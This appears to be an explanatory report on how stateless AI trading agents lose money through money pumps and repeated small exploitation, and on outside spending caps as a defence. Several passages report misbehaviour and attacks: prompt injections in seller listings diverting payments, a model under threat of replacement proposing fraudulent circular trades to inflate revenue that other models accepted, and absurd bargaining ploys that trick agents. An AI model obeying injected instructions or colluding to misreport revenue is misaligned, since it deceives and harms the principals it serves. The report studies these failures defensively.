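# Spending caps, allowlists and trade restrictions as protection for AI agents without memory

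## How small repeated trades can drain an agent that does not remember them

AI agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by searching, filling in forms, calling other software and, increasingly, paying for things. An owner may give an agent a wallet and let it renew subscriptions, buy data or trade digital goods without approving each payment. Many of these agents keep nothing from one session to the next, which exposes them to repeated small losses. A counterparty proposes a small exchange that leaves the agent slightly worse off, and the agent accepts. When the counterparty proposes it again a few minutes later, the agent cannot tell that it has already made this trade.

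Owners can guard against losses from repeated trades with limits outside the agent, such as spending caps, quotas on the number of trades, lists of permitted payees and rules against undoing a trade. How well each limit works depends on how the loss happens and how fast it grows. The clearest example is the money pump from decision theory, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it first held but less money.

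### From a cycle of preferences to a sure loss

A preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from weak preference, meaning "at least as good as", and uses it to define strict preference. An agent strictly prefers B to A if it takes B to be at least as good as A but does not take A to be at least as good as B. The standard theory also requires preferences to be transitive, so if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C must be at least as good as A. An agent that strictly prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C has cyclic preferences, which break this rule. None of the three options is best, because the agent would always rather have one of the others.

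In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson retells the earliest example of a money pump, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A dean offers a job candidate a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate chooses prestige when the difference in salary is small and salary when the difference is large. Holding the full professorship, he pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, which has a much higher salary. He then pays $20 to move up to associate professor and another $20 to move up to full professor, each time accepting a slightly lower salary. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

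The ring of preferences leads to a loss only under the further assumption that an agent that strictly prefers B to A will pay something for the swap, even if only a cent. An exploiter can then charge for at least one of the trades around the ring, and the agent ends up with A and less money than it started with. An agent unwilling to pay for any swap could refuse every fee and go around the ring without losing money.

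The simple version of the story exactly describes an agent that has no memory, and the owner of such an agent loses money whether or not anyone calls the agent irrational. Philosophers use the story to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, and the simple version is rather weak for that purpose. The candidate weighs each swap as if it were the only choice he would ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A candidate who saw all three offers coming could stop partway. The title of a question on the forum LessWrong, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, states the complaint. Gustafsson also concedes that losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality, and he goes on to build stronger versions for agents with foresight.

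### The licence example

Suppose an agent manages software licences for a small firm. A reseller offers three licences, A, B and C, and will swap any one for another for a $0.50 fee. The firm has told the agent to compare licences on seats, length of term and level of support, and to prefer whichever is better on most of these. The licences rank as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
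| Seats | C | B | A |
| Term | B | A | C |
| Support | A | C | B |

B beats A on seats and term. C beats B on seats and support. A beats C on term and support. The instruction looks sensible and the agent makes no slip in applying it, yet its preferences run in a ring. (Gustafsson mentions this route to a cycle, and a similar one through majority voting.)

The agent starts with A. The reseller offers B for A plus $0.50, and the agent accepts. In a new session, the reseller offers C for B plus $0.50, and the agent accepts. In a third session, the reseller offers A for C plus $0.50, and the agent accepts again. The agent now has A back and has paid $1.50.

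At 400 swaps a day, or one every 3.6 minutes, the agent pays $200 a day. After three days it has made 1,200 swaps, paid $600, and is back to holding licence A. A month of this costs $6,000. No single payment exceeds fifty cents, and each one buys something the agent prefers under its own instructions. The money belongs to the principal, the person or firm for whom the agent acts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes this point about any model whose choices cycle. The example assumes that the agent behaves this way, and how often current models do so is an empirical question.

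### What makes an agent stateless

A stateless agent starts each session with no record of earlier sessions, though it can read its present holdings and instructions. Its decision therefore depends only on its current holdings, the counterparty's current offer and its instructions. Earlier sessions affect the decision only through the holdings they left behind. If the same holdings, offer and instructions recur, the agent is as likely to accept as it was before, though its actual answer may differ because language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions.

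*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the game theory term "information set" for a group of decision points that look identical to the player. A player has perfect recall if it can always work out from its current information set everything it has observed and done so far, and imperfect recall otherwise. An extreme form of imperfect recall is absentmindedness, in which two points in the same set lie on a single path, so the player can pass through a situation twice without being able to tell. The licence agent is absentminded in this sense if it sees only its licence and the offer. When it holds A and is offered B, it cannot distinguish the first swap from the fourth or the four-hundredth.

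The agent can also see its balance, which drops by $1.50 with every circle, but the balance doesn't show where the money went. If it reads $340, the firm may have topped up the account or bought something else from it. A visible balance does make the first swap look different from the fourth, so the agent has ordinary imperfect recall, and absentmindedness returns only when a top-up brings the balance back to an earlier figure. This difference matters little to the owner. An agent that reads its full transaction history at the start of each session falls outside the definition.

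*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes missing memory from a short context window. The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, so the model can lose early events in a long session. An agent without a store of past episodes starts every episode as if it were the first and repeats its mistakes. Suppose the reseller made all its offers in one session and each swap took up 500 tokens (a token is about four characters). A window of 128,000 tokens, the guide's example, would hold the last 256 swaps, and three are enough to reveal the circle. If each swap opens a new session, the window contains none of the earlier swaps, however large it is.

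Agents are ordinarily stateless in this way. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do carry state forward, describes the usual design as "stateless between tasks by construction". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers who want memory have to add it. Anthropic's documentation for its *Memory tool*, for instance, describes a directory of files that persists between conversations, separate from the context window. An agent that uses such files is not stateless, however small its context window.

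### The loss formula, and losses without a cycle

The total loss is the loss per exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges that the agent accepts:

**L = ℓ × n**

In the licence example, ℓ is $0.50 and n is 400 a day, so L is $200 a day. If the loss varies from one exchange to the next, L is the sum of the individual losses. Since n depends on the number of offers, N, and the probability p that the agent accepts each one, the expected loss is ℓ × p × N. An agent that accepted only one swap in ten would lose an average of $20 a day from 400 offers, but $200 a day if the reseller made 4,000.

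The formula does not include preferences, and a cycle is only one way to make ℓ positive. Repeated small exploitation covers any pattern in which a counterparty gains a little from each of many exchanges. When the trades do not form a cycle, ℓ is the difference between what the agent gave up and what it needed to give up for the same result.

Overcharging is probably the most ordinary case. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online business for a simulated year, has them bargain repeatedly with the same suppliers. Each supplier has a fixed price below which it never sells, so a buyer should not pay more than the lowest price it has already got. The test does not show closed deals again, so an agent must keep its own price history, which a stateless buyer does not do. If the buyer got a part for $9.50 in March and pays $10.00 in April, it has lost $0.50, and 400 such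 purchases cost it $200, as much as a day of licence swaps. A buyer can lose money this way even if its preferences are consistent.

Sellers who misdescribe their goods can drain an agent in much the same way. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low quality, and the buyer discovers the difference only after paying. A buyer that remembers the purchase can avoid that seller in the next round, but one without memory has to rely on market records such as seller ratings. If the market keeps no such records, the buyer can repeat the same bad purchase indefinitely.

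An agent can also give money away as a seller. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99% of its customers. After someone pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days. Claudius was an early agent, so the episode is limited evidence about newer ones, but it shows how an agent can lose money by giving up a modest sum on most of its sales.

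An agent can lose money through needless fees and duplicate purchases without any bargaining. If it pays $2 for express handling of a file that would have arrived instantly anyway, it loses $2 each time. If it buys a $4 market report, forgets the purchase and can't see the report among its holdings, it may buy another copy in the next session. Every copy after the first wastes the full $4, so 51 purchases waste $200.

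Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) prove in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* that the most a trader can extract from a buyer through a money pump equals the least the buyer must be overpaying, whatever well-behaved tastes one attributes to the buyer. In their example, a consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are $1 and $2. Later the prices are $2 and $1, and the consumer buys two of the first and one of the second. Each basket costs $5, for a total of $10. Buying the same baskets in the opposite order would have cost $4 each, or $8 in total. A trader who buys the baskets in the cheaper order and supplies them to the consumer in the original order makes $2 and ends up with no change in stock.

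An agent can be overcharged even if its purchases contain no money pumps. If a supplier charges it the same inflated price every time, buying in a different order would not save money, so a search for money pumps would find nothing while the overcharging continued. Any safeguard that looks only for circular trades would also miss it.

### Why cheap, repeatable offers favour the exploiter

Refusals cost the exploiter very little. If each offer costs c to make and each accepted offer brings in g, the exploiter profits on average whenever p, the probability that the agent accepts, is greater than c/g. Suppose the licence reseller spends a tenth of a cent on each automated offer and gains $0.50 on each swap. It makes money if the agent accepts more than one offer in 500, so an agent that turns down 99% of bad trades is still worth pursuing.

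The reseller can also learn from each answer the agent gives. Suppose the agent will pay a fee up to some fixed limit, between nothing and $1.00, for a given swap. The reseller can find that limit to the nearest cent in seven offers by halving the range each time. A human buyer would probably become suspicious after seven odd quotes in a row for the same thing, but the stateless agent doesn't remember the earlier quotes.

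A buyer that knows the seller is learning has reason to refuse a profitable offer. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) describes a seller that raises its price after an acceptance. In its example, a buyer values the good at 15 and is offered it at 3. If the buyer accepts, the seller asks for 20 in the next round and, once the buyer refuses, charges 10 in every later round. If the buyer refuses the offer of 3, the seller charges 1 in every later round. When later rounds count somewhat less than earlier ones, refusing is worth 28 to the buyer and accepting is worth less than 19. A buyer that judges the first offer by itself sees a gain of 12 and accepts, and it later pays 10 per round instead of 1.

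An experiment suggests that repeated trials benefit the side that learns from them. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had an automated opponent bargain with language-model agents over how to split 100 points. The opponent's only feedback was its own profit. It tried variations on its strategy, kept the most profitable ones and varied those again, while the agent it faced stayed the same. Its average profit rose from about 20, roughly what an even split would give it after costs, to between 39 and 65, depending on the model it faced. Bargaining over points differs too much from swapping licences for these figures to carry over, but a stateless agent is likewise a fixed target until its owner changes the model or the instructions.

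The exploiter also doesn't need to predict what the agent will do on any given occasion. Lanier and colleagues compare a trader who can foresee every price and purchase with one who knows only how often each price and purchase tends to occur. Over a long enough run, both extract the same average amount per period.

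## How readily AI agents accept losing exchanges

To predict the loss from repeated small exploitation, an owner needs to know how much the agent loses per exchange (ℓ) and how often it accepts (p). Researchers have measured both, but rarely together and rarely over more than one session. No published experiment appears to have run a full money pump on a deployed stateless agent, charging for every swap, opening a new session for every offer and counting the completed cycles. Most studies either ask a model for its preferences without any trade or run a single negotiation.

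A single negotiation is better evidence about a stateless agent than about one with memory, because an agent that remembers a bad deal may refuse the next one. A stateless agent in the same situation is no less likely to accept again. A single test doesn't capture what the counterparty learns over repeated deals, which would usually increase the agent's loss.

### Preference cycles in current models

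Current models seem to have few cyclic preferences, at least when they choose between investments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on choices between portfolios, each described only by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers asked each question in a separate session, which is also how a stateless agent receives offers. For the seven models with public weights, they read the internal score the model gave each letter. For the five closed models, they mostly asked the same question many times and counted the answers.

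In the test for cycles, models compared each pair among three portfolios. A model that favoured the first over the second, and the second over the third, passed if it also favoured the first over the third. Four models passed every time, and seven passed between 95.7% and 99.4% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst, with cycles in about one case in seven, though chance variation in the sampled answers may account for some of those. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it.

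The same models did much worse at ignoring features that should not matter. When offered two identical portfolios labeled A and B, most models nearly always picked the same letter. In another test, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed their odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The table gives the scores of six of the models, where 1 is perfect.

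| Model | Avoids cycles | Treats identical options alike | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

GPT-4o's 0.009 in the middle column means it picked one of the two letters more than 99% of the time. Gemma 4's 0.122 in the last column means the worse option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of roughly 15.

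The researchers consider the letter bias harmless because a model that chooses between identical portfolios ends up with the same portfolio either way. The bias could still hurt the owner of a trading agent, since a reseller who writes the offers decides which licence comes first and can add a plainly worse licence to the list. If the agent rates two licences almost equally, this might be enough to get it to accept a $0.50 swap. The cycle scores do not rule this out, because the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before they looked for cycles. An agent in a market usually sees an offer in only one order.

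A model with a perfect score can also make some bad choices. The tests measure which option the model is more likely to choose, so a model that picks the worse portfolio twice in a hundred tries still passes. If a stateless agent accepted bad swaps at that rate, it would take 8 of the reseller's 400 daily offers and lose $4.

These scores also don't show that the licence agent is protected, because its cycle comes from the firm's instruction to prefer whichever licence is better on most points. A model whose own preferences were perfectly consistent would still go around the cycle if it followed that instruction.

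An older test was also only partly reassuring. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4 produced fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and when the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether it wanted to remove it, it always said it did, but a stateless agent in the middle of a trade has nobody to point out the cycle.

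### Manipulation in simulated markets

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers studied how agents respond when sellers try to mislead them. In the paper's simulated market, assistant agents buy meals or building work for customers from agents that represent businesses. A customer gets value from an order only if it includes every item and amenity they asked for, so an agent that buys from the wrong business wastes all the money it spends.

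Some businesses in the experiment put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up reviews and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, which are passages written to look like instructions to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to mislead, and the injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

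Every model favored the first proposal it received, which a seller could exploit without lying. The agents accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. GPT-4.1 was the most even-handed, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A seller that always answers first could probably charge a little more than its competitors and still win the sale. A buyer without memory would give it the same advantage at every purchase. The experiment counted choices but did not measure how much extra a fast seller could charge.

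A later paper by Huang, Payne and colleagues, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, reduced the market to one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans that it values at $4 each, so it makes a loss if it accepts less than that per bean. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to agree on a price.

The researchers then had a model write about 30,000 bargaining strategies, roughly twelve for each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of which had nothing to do with trade. In one strategy, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claims that a mathematical problem in its wallet software prevents it from paying more than $3 a bean. Most people would laugh at this, but models engage with such stories. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training covers familiar bargaining tricks but not absurd ones.

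When GPT-5 bargained against itself 1,000 times without these strategies, neither side made a loss. Against a buyer that used them, GPT-5 made a loss as the seller in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The effect on GPT-5 is small, since a true loss rate of up to about 0.3% could still produce no losses in 1,000 negotiations.

At 400 attempts a day, a seller with GPT-5's rate would still make two losing sales, and one with Qwen3-4B's rate would make 68. These rates are averages over thousands of different strategies, but an exploiter can drop the ones that fail and repeat one that works on a seller without memory. The published rates don't separate strategies that work reliably from those that worked once by luck, so they probably understate what a patient exploiter could achieve.

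### Purchases above the stated budget

Many owners just tell the agent how much it may spend. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested how well models follow such an instruction. Nine models bargained with one another, as both buyers and sellers, over electronics, vehicles and property. Buyers had instructions to reject any deal above their budget, and sellers, who knew the wholesale cost, had instructions not to go below it. Nothing outside the models enforced either limit.

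The buyers usually stayed within budget, but none of the nine models always did. The share of purchases above budget was 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.18% for GPT-4.1, 2.73% for o3, 6.25% for GPT-3.5 and 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of sales below cost ranged from 0.31% for o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B. These models are now old, and the test was hard. Two of the five budget levels were at or below the seller's cost, so the buyer often had to walk away to stay within budget. When the budget was at or above the retail price, no buyer exceeded it.

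Buyers with generous budgets lost money in a different way. They tended to accept the first price within their budget, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Some told the seller their budget, the seller used it as a starting point, and they paid more than the retail price. An owner who raises an agent's budget to keep the agent from exceeding it can therefore lose money through weaker bargaining instead.

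Model quality also affected the price. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker buyers paid between 1.10% and 2.09% more than a strong buyer when dealing with a strong seller. On a $25 purchase, 2% is $0.50, the same as the fee for one licence swap.

Training can reduce this loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized model as a buyer by rewarding it after each negotiation. For a completed deal the reward was

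**R = (B − P) / |B − C|**

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price it paid and C the seller's cost. With a budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30, a buyer that pays $35 earns 0.75 and one that pays $50 earns nothing. Walking away also earns nothing, which makes it the best choice when the seller's cost is above the budget. If the buyer proposed a price above its budget, the negotiation ended at once with a penalty of −1.

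Before training, the model opened with offers close to its whole budget. It first learned to open very low, which made many negotiations fail, and then learned to argue for its low offers. By the end it got better prices than models more than ten times its size. Liu and colleagues also track how often the buyer goes over budget, but they count proposals, whether or not the seller accepts. Zhu and colleagues counted purchases, so the two results are not comparable.

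### Trades with real goods

In *Project Deal* (2026), one of two experiments Anthropic has run with real money, Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week without anyone approving individual deals. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs that did not lead to real exchanges, Anthropic gave some participants Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

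The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences given a median price of only $12. A buyer who lost $2.45 per purchase would lose $200, a full day of licence swaps, in about 82 purchases. The participants with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for those with the stronger model. An owner who reviews purchases one at a time may therefore miss a loss of this size. This experiment is probably a mild case, because the agents were trading on behalf of colleagues and the company did not encourage them to exploit one another.

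One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Its only information about him came from an interview with Claude that lasted less than ten minutes, and he presumably hadn't mentioned the snowboard.

The shop in Project Vend is the closest real case of losses that recur over weeks. Besides the discounts that returned within days, the shopkeeper Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, sold them at a loss and gave some goods away. Anthropic had given Claudius note-taking tools, so it was not stateless, but it went on making the same kinds of mistake. It is therefore unclear from this case how much of the loss came from missing memory and how much from a readiness to please customers.

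The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Staff who tried to trick Claudius still sometimes succeeded, so the improvement was greater with ordinary customers than with hostile ones.

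Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent with the title of CEO. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled. The manager also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the manager may have done more harm than good, and notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

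### Tests over many exchanges

A few studies follow agents through a long series of trades, but these agents have memory. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation, prompts the agent to choose its strategy in light of its past dealings with the opponent, which an agent without memory could not do.

In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), models including the recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran six firms in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Each agent kept its full history, or a summary when the history grew too long. Claude Sonnet 5.5 bought raw coffee for about $4 a kilogram, while the other models paid between $5 and $7. Evidently, an agent can overpay by a dollar or more per kilogram, day after day, even with a record of its past purchases.

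Some agents in the same study agreed to circular trades. Sugiura and colleagues told two competing coffee roasters that they would be replaced if they missed a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra, running one of them, proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at a hugely inflated price, so that both could report the sales as revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro agreed in all three runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two of three, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused. The two payments cancel out, so neither firm drains the other as in a money pump, but the result shows that some recent models will accept a pointless circular trade if their instructions reward the trade itself. Adding one sentence that forbade fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades.

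*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) looks for inconsistent beliefs instead of inconsistent preferences. It tests whether a trader could profit from the probabilities a model assigns to related statements, for example by betting on both a statement and its opposite. Removing the inconsistencies did not always make the model more accurate. Forcing it to give two wordings of the same claim the same probability lowered its accuracy on those pairs from 50.0% to 46.8%. An agent can likewise be consistent enough to avoid a money pump and still be wrong about what a licence is worth.

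None of these results can replace a test of the whole ring, because the speed of a money pump depends mostly on the swap the agent is least likely to accept. Suppose the licence agent accepts B for A and C for B 90% of the time, but A for C only 5% of the time. The reseller repeats each offer until the agent accepts it, which takes 1/p offers on average. A full circle takes about 1.1 + 1.1 + 20, or roughly 22 offers. At 400 offers a day, the agent completes 18 circles and loses $27 a day. If it never accepts A for C, it stops after two swaps and loses $1 in total. Yet its average acceptance rate over the three swaps is nearly the same in both cases, at about 62% and 60%.

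## Why the limit must keep a record outside the agent

Better models accept fewer bad trades, but at 400 offers a day even a low acceptance rate costs money. An owner may therefore want to decide beforehand how much the agent can lose. Precommitment means restricting a later choice in advance because one expects to choose badly. The usual example is Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still sail past them.

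A resolution, a rule or a barrier can restrict an agent's later choices. The agent can resolve to make no more than ten swaps a day and remember the resolution. The owner can write that rule into the instructions, which the agent rereads every session. Or the owner can put a barrier in the agent's surroundings, such as a wallet that stops paying once the day's total reaches $20. Odysseus's ropes were a barrier, and they held even when he wanted to get free.

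A stateless agent loses its resolutions when a session ends. The other two methods carry over to the next session, but a rule in the instructions helps only if the agent can tell when the rule applies.

### Replies to the money pump

Philosophers have proposed several ways for an agent with cyclic preferences to escape a money pump. One, which Gustafsson traces to Frederic Schick (1986), is to anticipate the later offers. Suppose the licence agent knows that the reseller will offer B for A, then C for B, then A for C, and will then stop. It can reason backwards from the last offer. If it held C, it would pay for A, so accepting C would leave it with A and $1.50 less than it started with. It would rather keep B, so it would refuse C. It therefore buys B at the first offer and keeps it, paying only $0.50.

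This reply needs knowledge of future offers and no record of the past, so a stateless agent could use it within a session. But a reseller can design offers that exploit foresight. Gustafsson calls one such scheme the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose an agent holds licence A, and a reseller first offers to go away for $0.50. If the agent declines, the reseller will offer C for A without a fee, and if the agent declines that too, B for A. The agent works out that it would accept B, because it prefers B to A. Declining C would therefore leave it with B, and it prefers C to B, so it would accept C. Declining the first offer would then leave it with C, and it prefers A to C, so it pays $0.50 to keep A. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

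The reseller can make the same proposal in the next session. At 400 proposals a day, an agent that looks ahead perfectly within each session but remembers nothing between them loses $200, as much as an agent with no foresight.

Edward McClennen's reply is resolute choice: the agent sticks to its plan even when it would choose differently had it never adopted that plan. A resolute licence agent would plan to keep A and turn down every swap. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit such an agent, but argues that rationality applies to each action separately and so does not require resoluteness. Gustafsson goes further and rejects all six accounts he finds of how resolute choice might work.

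An owner cares less about whether resolute choice is rational than about what information it requires from earlier sessions. An agent that follows its plan against its present preference must still have the plan. An agent that refuses a swap because it could once have kept A for free must know that it once held A. A stateless agent has no record of that lost chance and so cannot consider it, whether or not Gustafsson is right to object that the chance is a sunk cost and should not affect the present choice.

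Two of the accounts of how a plan works suit an owner better. In the first, a plan changes the agent's preferences, which an owner can do by editing the instructions. Replacing "prefer whichever is better on most points" with a fixed ranking of the licences would end the cycle without any record of past trades, though it would not stop a supplier from overcharging. Gustafsson regards such a change as a victory for the money-pump argument, since it concedes that the original preferences were at fault. In the second, a plan makes it impossible for the agent to depart from it. Gustafsson replies that tying oneself to the mast is an extra option that the original problem did not include, but an owner can add it.

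*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more recent reply concerning agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent may neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good, and a small change in price may not create a preference. Suppose the licence agent's preferences between A and B are incomplete in this way. If the reseller offers to swap its A for B for free and then offers A back for $0.50, the agent may well accept both offers. The essay proposes a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down. The agent gave up A, and getting A back after paying $0.50 is strictly worse than having kept it, so under this policy the agent keeps B.

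The policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming trades and it can reason backwards from the last of them. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it turned down. In the licence example, where strict preferences form a ring, even a perfect memory would not be enough. After giving up A for B, the agent must refuse C because it ranks C below A. When the reseller offers C again, the agent has turned down both A and C. The policy forbids it to take C, which it ranks below A, and also to keep B, which it ranks below C.

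### The same answer every time

An agent without recall cannot solve this problem by reasoning more carefully. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absentminded driver planning his way home from a bar. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and the driver knows he will not remember whether he has already passed one, so his strategy must prescribe the same action at both. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so no deterministic plan gets him home.

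He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability q at each exit, he gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q². His expected payoff is

**4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²**

which is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even then, q has to be the same at both exits.

Piccione and Rubinstein found it paradoxical that the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan once he is on the road. If he planned to continue, he should think at each exit that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, and leaving then seems to be worth 2, compared with 1 for continuing. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also treats the difficulty as only apparent.

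An owner can largely ignore this dispute because, like the driver at the bar, the owner chooses the rule beforehand. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organization whose members act at different times on the same simple instructions. A stateless agent's sessions are much like those members.

For a purchase that is good once and useless afterwards, the owner faces much the same choice as the driver. Suppose a seller offers the agent a licence audit for $0.50. The first audit of the day is worth $20 to the firm and the rest are worth nothing, and the agent can't see whether it has already bought one. If it accepts each of N offers with probability p, the firm's expected gain for the day is

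**20 × (1 − (1 − p)^N) − 0.50 × p × N**

With 400 offers, the best probability is about 0.92%. The table compares it with other rules.

| Rule | 400 offers | 4,000 offers | 40,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy | −$180.00 | −$1,980.00 | −$19,980.00 |
| Buy with probability 0.92% | $17.66 | $1.60 | −$164.00 |
| Never buy | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Buy once, using an outside count | $19.50 | $19.50 | $19.50 |

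Buying at random works surprisingly well if the owner knows how many offers will come. But the seller controls that number, N, and for any p above zero the term 0.50 × p × N grows without limit as N increases. Only p = 0 is safe against a seller who can repeat an offer indefinitely, but then the agent misses the one audit worth buying.

Forgetting can also cause losses for an agent with consistent preferences. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent receives an offer once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and it cannot tell these occasions apart. The offer pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. An agent that gives heads and tails equal probability each time expects to gain five cents, so it accepts. But on tails it accepts twice and loses $2, which makes its average loss $0.45 per toss. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'".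 An agent that accounts for the extra offer on tails gives heads a probability of one third and refuses. A seller could set a similar trap by repeating only the offers that lose the buyer money.

### Rules the agent cannot apply

Suppose the owner adds a limit of ten swaps a day to the agent's instructions. The agent reads the limit in every session, finds no earlier swaps and accepts the offer. It makes 400 swaps this way, each within the limit as far as it can tell.

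*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a class of such failures in which an agent makes a tool call (a request to other software, such as a wallet) that breaks a policy, but the facts that make the call a violation are missing from the agent's context. The model's judgement is then unreliable, even if it would otherwise follow the policy.

Models also exceed limits they could keep track of. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under explicit constraints, found that every model it tested violated constraints in more than half of the test cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83% of them. The resource limits that models broke most often were those on the number of tool calls. When GPT-5.1 reasoned at greater length, it followed limits on particular tools more closely but broke the overall limit more often, perhaps because it explored more. These models are about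 a year old and newer ones may count better, but better counting would not help an agent that starts every count at zero.

A written rule can still work if the session contains everything the rule depends on. An agent can tell whether a payment is above $25 or whether a trade is a licence swap, but it can't tell whether this is the eleventh swap of the day.

### Why single-payment checks cannot bound a total

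An owner could move the check out of the agent and into an enforcement point, a component that approves or refuses transactions and that the agent cannot alter. This is not enough if the enforcement point also checks each payment separately.

1. The harm lies in the sequence of payments. One $0.50 swap may be useful, while 400 a day are not.
2. A fixed check that reads only the current payment treats identical payments alike. It approves all 400 swaps or none.
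3. To approve some and refuse the rest, the check must use something that changes as payments accumulate, such as a running total.
4. A stateless agent carries no such total from one session to the next.
5. Some component outside the agent must therefore keep it.

A check without a record is in the same position as the absentminded driver. It could approve payments at random or only at certain hours, but the number it approves would still grow with the number of offers.

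Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), shows that a sequence of trades can be harmful even when it doesn't form a circle. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each applying slightly more electric current than the last. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking when he judges it separately. If he always takes it, he ends in agony that no fortune would make up for.

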